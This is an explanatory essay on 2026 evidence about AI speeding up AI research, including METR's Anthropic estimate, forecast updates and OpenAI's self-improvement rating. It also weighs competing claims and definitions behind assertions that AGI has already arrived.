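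The two figures can both be roughly right. For example, a project might take 100 hours, 40 of them spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. If AI makes the other 60 hours of work 12 times faster, the project takes 45 hours and finishes 2.2 times as fast. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and in May it had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing (METR, 2026).

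METR's estimate has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. He defended the removals by saying the details could show competitors how to go faster.

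Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings. The same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued there was no sign of an intelligence explosion, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. People may disagree partly because they can see different models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models, which Naam could not have examined.

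Limits on computing power could still slow progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes part of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which companies could expand quickly while it was a small share of their spending. Once it is a large share, they can expand it only as fast as their total computation, and the post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect training computation to grow more slowly. METR saw no major bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the investigation and had little confidence in the answer.

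Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched this acceleration, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

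If a model gave an observation a very low probability, the observation is a reason to doubt the model as well as the old date. Selecting the futures that match the observation also favors those in which growth was already explosive. Adding a second condition, that the speedup had been 1.2 times in May, moved the predicted dates later. Mowshowitz thought the update went in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

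On November 17, OpenAI made a related claim about two of its own models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. In a passage from its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol doesn't. It adds that Astra is the first model at that level it has released to the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the same ratings.

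In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "High" meant a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. The framework put fully automated AI research at the level above, Critical. OpenAI has also written that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. An assistant that good could speed up research considerably, but a High rating does not show that OpenAI would rather lose its engineers than its AI.

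## The claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived

While forecasters argued over how many years away AGI was, some people said it was already here. Four academics made the most careful case for this in *Nature* in February 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra existed. In September, two technology executives made much the same claim about Astra but gave far less argument for it.

### The argument in *Nature*

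Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks called their article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. It was an invited comment, not a research paper. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describe an argument with four steps:

1. People have general intelligence, although nobody is good at everything. So general intelligence can't require perfection, mastery of every subject or superhuman ability.
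2. What it does require is breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. A machine with both doesn't have to work like a brain.
3. People judge each other's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside anyone's head. It is fair to judge machines in the same way.
4. Current language models do well enough to qualify.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for AGI into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 Turing test judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The middle tier is expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say models have reached the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would be unfair because very few people reach it.

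They also argue that models can be intelligent even though they act only when asked, because an oracle like the one at Delphi would count as intelligent if it always answered correctly. They say a body isn't necessary either, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. To the objection that models need far more data than a child does, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one year. Chollet would reject that last reply, since he defines intelligence by how little practice a learner needs.

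The comparison with individual people is the best part of the argument. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, yet most people would say that a person with severe amnesia still has general intelligence. By that standard, one missing ability doesn't disqualify a machine. But the same person would not match a well-educated adult in every ability and might be unable to hold most jobs, so the argument doesn't work for the stricter definitions.

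Chen and colleagues also start from a stricter definition than they end up using. They begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later dismiss the demand for a body as a bias toward humans. The philosopher Daniel Story objected in the comments at Daily Nous that a definition based on human tasks already has that bias, and that some of those tasks involve controlling a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", and so answers the question in Chen and colleagues' title with yes in one sense and no in another.

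### What behavior can show

Two replies in *Nature* disputed the third step, the claim that behavior is enough. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces intelligent behavior, and the concept of intelligence comes from human beings. Engineers do know how a language model works, because they built it to predict tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the model's behavior, so we don't need to suppose that the model understands anything. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behavior that the mechanism can't explain.

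It is hard to see how any machine could pass that test, because even an intelligent program's behavior would follow from its mechanism. An explanation at the level of tokens also doesn't show how predicting tokens produced a correct proof, which is what most people want to know.

Tim Maudlin, another philosopher commenting at Daily Nous, has a better version of the objection. An enormous look-up table could hold a good reply to every possible typed message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Behavior alone therefore can't prove intelligence, and we can reasonably consider how a system came to behave as it does. This point about evidence is sound, because an exam score is weaker evidence of ability for a model that may have trained on the questions than for a student who hasn't seen them. But a table contains only the answers that somebody put there, and AI systems have since proved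 theorems that nobody had proved before.

In the longer version of the other reply, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues mistake high scores for flexible competence in the real world. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but they did not show a difference that matters a great deal in practice. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers even when the input said that the matter was uncertain.

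Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim about history is weaker. They say that AGI originally meant robust, adaptable competence, and that others later watered the term down by tying it to economic output. But Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest known, was already about doing industrial and military work. Their remarks on mathematics are also out of date. They described AI's proofs as recombinations of known techniques, applied to problems that were sometimes open only because few people had tried them. Many people had tried to solve the Navier-Stokes problem before OpenAI announced a solution in September, though mathematicians still have to confirm the written proof.

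### Brockman and Huang

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. At a briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and possibly to this model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

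He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and recalled that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize.

Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X without hedging that "AGI has arrived". He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of the company that built the data center, and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. OpenAI's own launch posts listed benchmark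 scores and did not use the term AGI.

Huang's financial interest doesn't make him wrong. A bigger problem is that he had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, as Fortune reported. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he then meant an AI able to create a company worth $1 billion. If AGI existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra in September, unless Huang had changed what he meant by it.

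The AGI Society found no definition in either man's statement. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman, saying he was using OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans". That phrase would still leave much undefined. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans it refers to, what the systems are supposed to be smarter at, and with what tools.

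### Seventy-five years of proposed tests

Since neither man had named a test, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. It published the comparison on September 10. These are some of the entries and scores:

| Test | What the system must do | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | pass for a person in conversation | results from earlier GPT models |
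| Lovelace Test | create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it | results from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | learn unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operate ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | do technical work by typing commands | 57.9% |
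| Humanity's Last Exam | answer expert questions, with tools | 57.2% |

Astra came close to full marks on two of these benchmarks and fell well short on the other three. On AutomationBench, another recent test, it scored 41.4%. For the two oldest tests in the table, the evidence came from Astra's predecessors.

Several other proposed tests cover abilities that none of these scores measure. In the Coffee Test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's house and make coffee. The Robot Student Test requires it to enroll at a university and earn a degree, and the Employment Test requires it to do paid jobs that people do. The AGI Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

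It also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra found the Navier-Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it. Readers could easily have taken the result as support for the two statements, because OpenAI announced it within days of them.

### Marcus's ten tasks

Marcus answered Huang within hours. He said that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports. He pointed to ten tasks from a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The other party to the bet was Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI and is more optimistic about AI progress. Marcus and Brundage drew the tasks from two of Marcus's earlier essays:

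- follow a new film, and a new novel, well enough to explain the plot and the characters' motives (two tasks)
- write biographies without made-up facts, and legal briefs without made-up cases (two tasks)
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check
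- produce, with little or no human help, a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize (three tasks)

They agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

The advisory firm Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The threshold makes such tasks hard to avoid. Only seven of the tasks don't involve a prize, so a system that did all seven perfectly would still need to produce work of prize-winning quality in at least one field. Hardly any adults could do that, and Chen and colleagues would put such a discovery in their superhuman tier.

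Marcus has a partial defense. Eight successes would be strong *evidence* of AGI, but a system with seven could still be AGI. He also chose the tasks well before Astra came out, so he didn't raise the standard in response to it. But then Huang can learn from the list only what would convince Marcus, not whether AGI has arrived. Marcus also helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which sets the standard at the abilities of a well-educated adult and requires no prizes. Astra's score on that test would have answered Huang more directly.

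People who used the term long before the companies took it up also disagree. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that "we got AGI when we started to have language", meaning with the first large language models. He treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, so he counts the early language models as general even though they were not very good, and a pocket calculator as narrow even though it is superhuman. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do. Goertzel uses Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

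### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones had tried to analyze this kind of disagreement systematically in June 2026, three months before Astra. The claim he tested, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, held only under the definitions based on task performance. He attributes the claim's appeal to its mix of an easy standard, "many cognitive tasks", with one that sounds demanding, "a well-educated adult". But the researchers who turned the second phrase into a test found large gaps, such as the missing memory, which the claim omits. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing models with individual people and saying openly that a machine need not do everything.

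Aguilera Briones would also ask who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, who can check, and who may change it. Huang's statement does badly on all of these questions because he profits from the claim, no outside body certified it, and he stated no definition that anyone could check or revise.

The exercise relied on a single scorer, whose work still needs outside validation, and used a simplified claim that Aguilera Briones wrote for the purpose. His sources are from 2024 and 2025, when the best contest entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%, so Astra's results challenge his verdict under the learning-based definitions more than his other verdicts. Even under those definitions, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

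### Dates and what they are dates for

Predictions from industry leaders have the same problem. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. By this he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with him, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029.

| Who | Date given for AGI | What it means there |
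|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | the first large language models | generality at any level of skill |
| Chen and colleagues | by February 2026 | the breadth and depth of an individual person |
| Huang | March 2026, then September 2026 | an AI that could create a $1 billion company, then no definition |
| Brockman | about September 2026 | whatever most people's threshold is |
| Legg | 50% by 2028 | the cognitive abilities that people typically have |
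| Hassabis | 2028 or 2029 | human-level AI that is consistent and keeps learning |

The two DeepMind founders give similar dates, but Hassabis is probably forecasting something harder to achieve, since he lists continual learning among the problems still to solve. If so, he expects faster progress than the other founder, even though his date is no earlier. His dates may also be meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. According to Tom's Guide, he has acknowledged that some of his urgent language has this purpose.

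Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank had predicted AGI by 2030, according to TechSpot (2026). Altman has since called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, so it is hard to say what would now fulfill his prediction.

A shared definition doesn't produce agreement either. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, all 103 researchers answered questions about the same kind of system, one that at least matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech.ro reports that 22.3% said such a system already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. Some of the spread may come from how each person read "a wide range", but the rest must come from different views of what current systems can do.

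The 22.3% is only 23 people. Even if they were a random sample, the true share among all researchers could easily be anywhere from about 14% to 30%, and nothing suggests that the sample was random. The respondents worked in many areas of AI, and anyone who had contributed to a preprint could qualify. About 6% also said that superintelligence already exists, so some respondents may have been using these terms very loosely.

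The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the approach to AGI to a drive toward the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. When the car is a thousand miles away, the passengers can agree on the destination and roughly how long the trip will take. The region has no exact edge, but that doesn't matter yet because fifty miles is a small part of the trip. In the last fifty miles, the passengers can agree on exactly where the car is and still argue about whether they have arrived.
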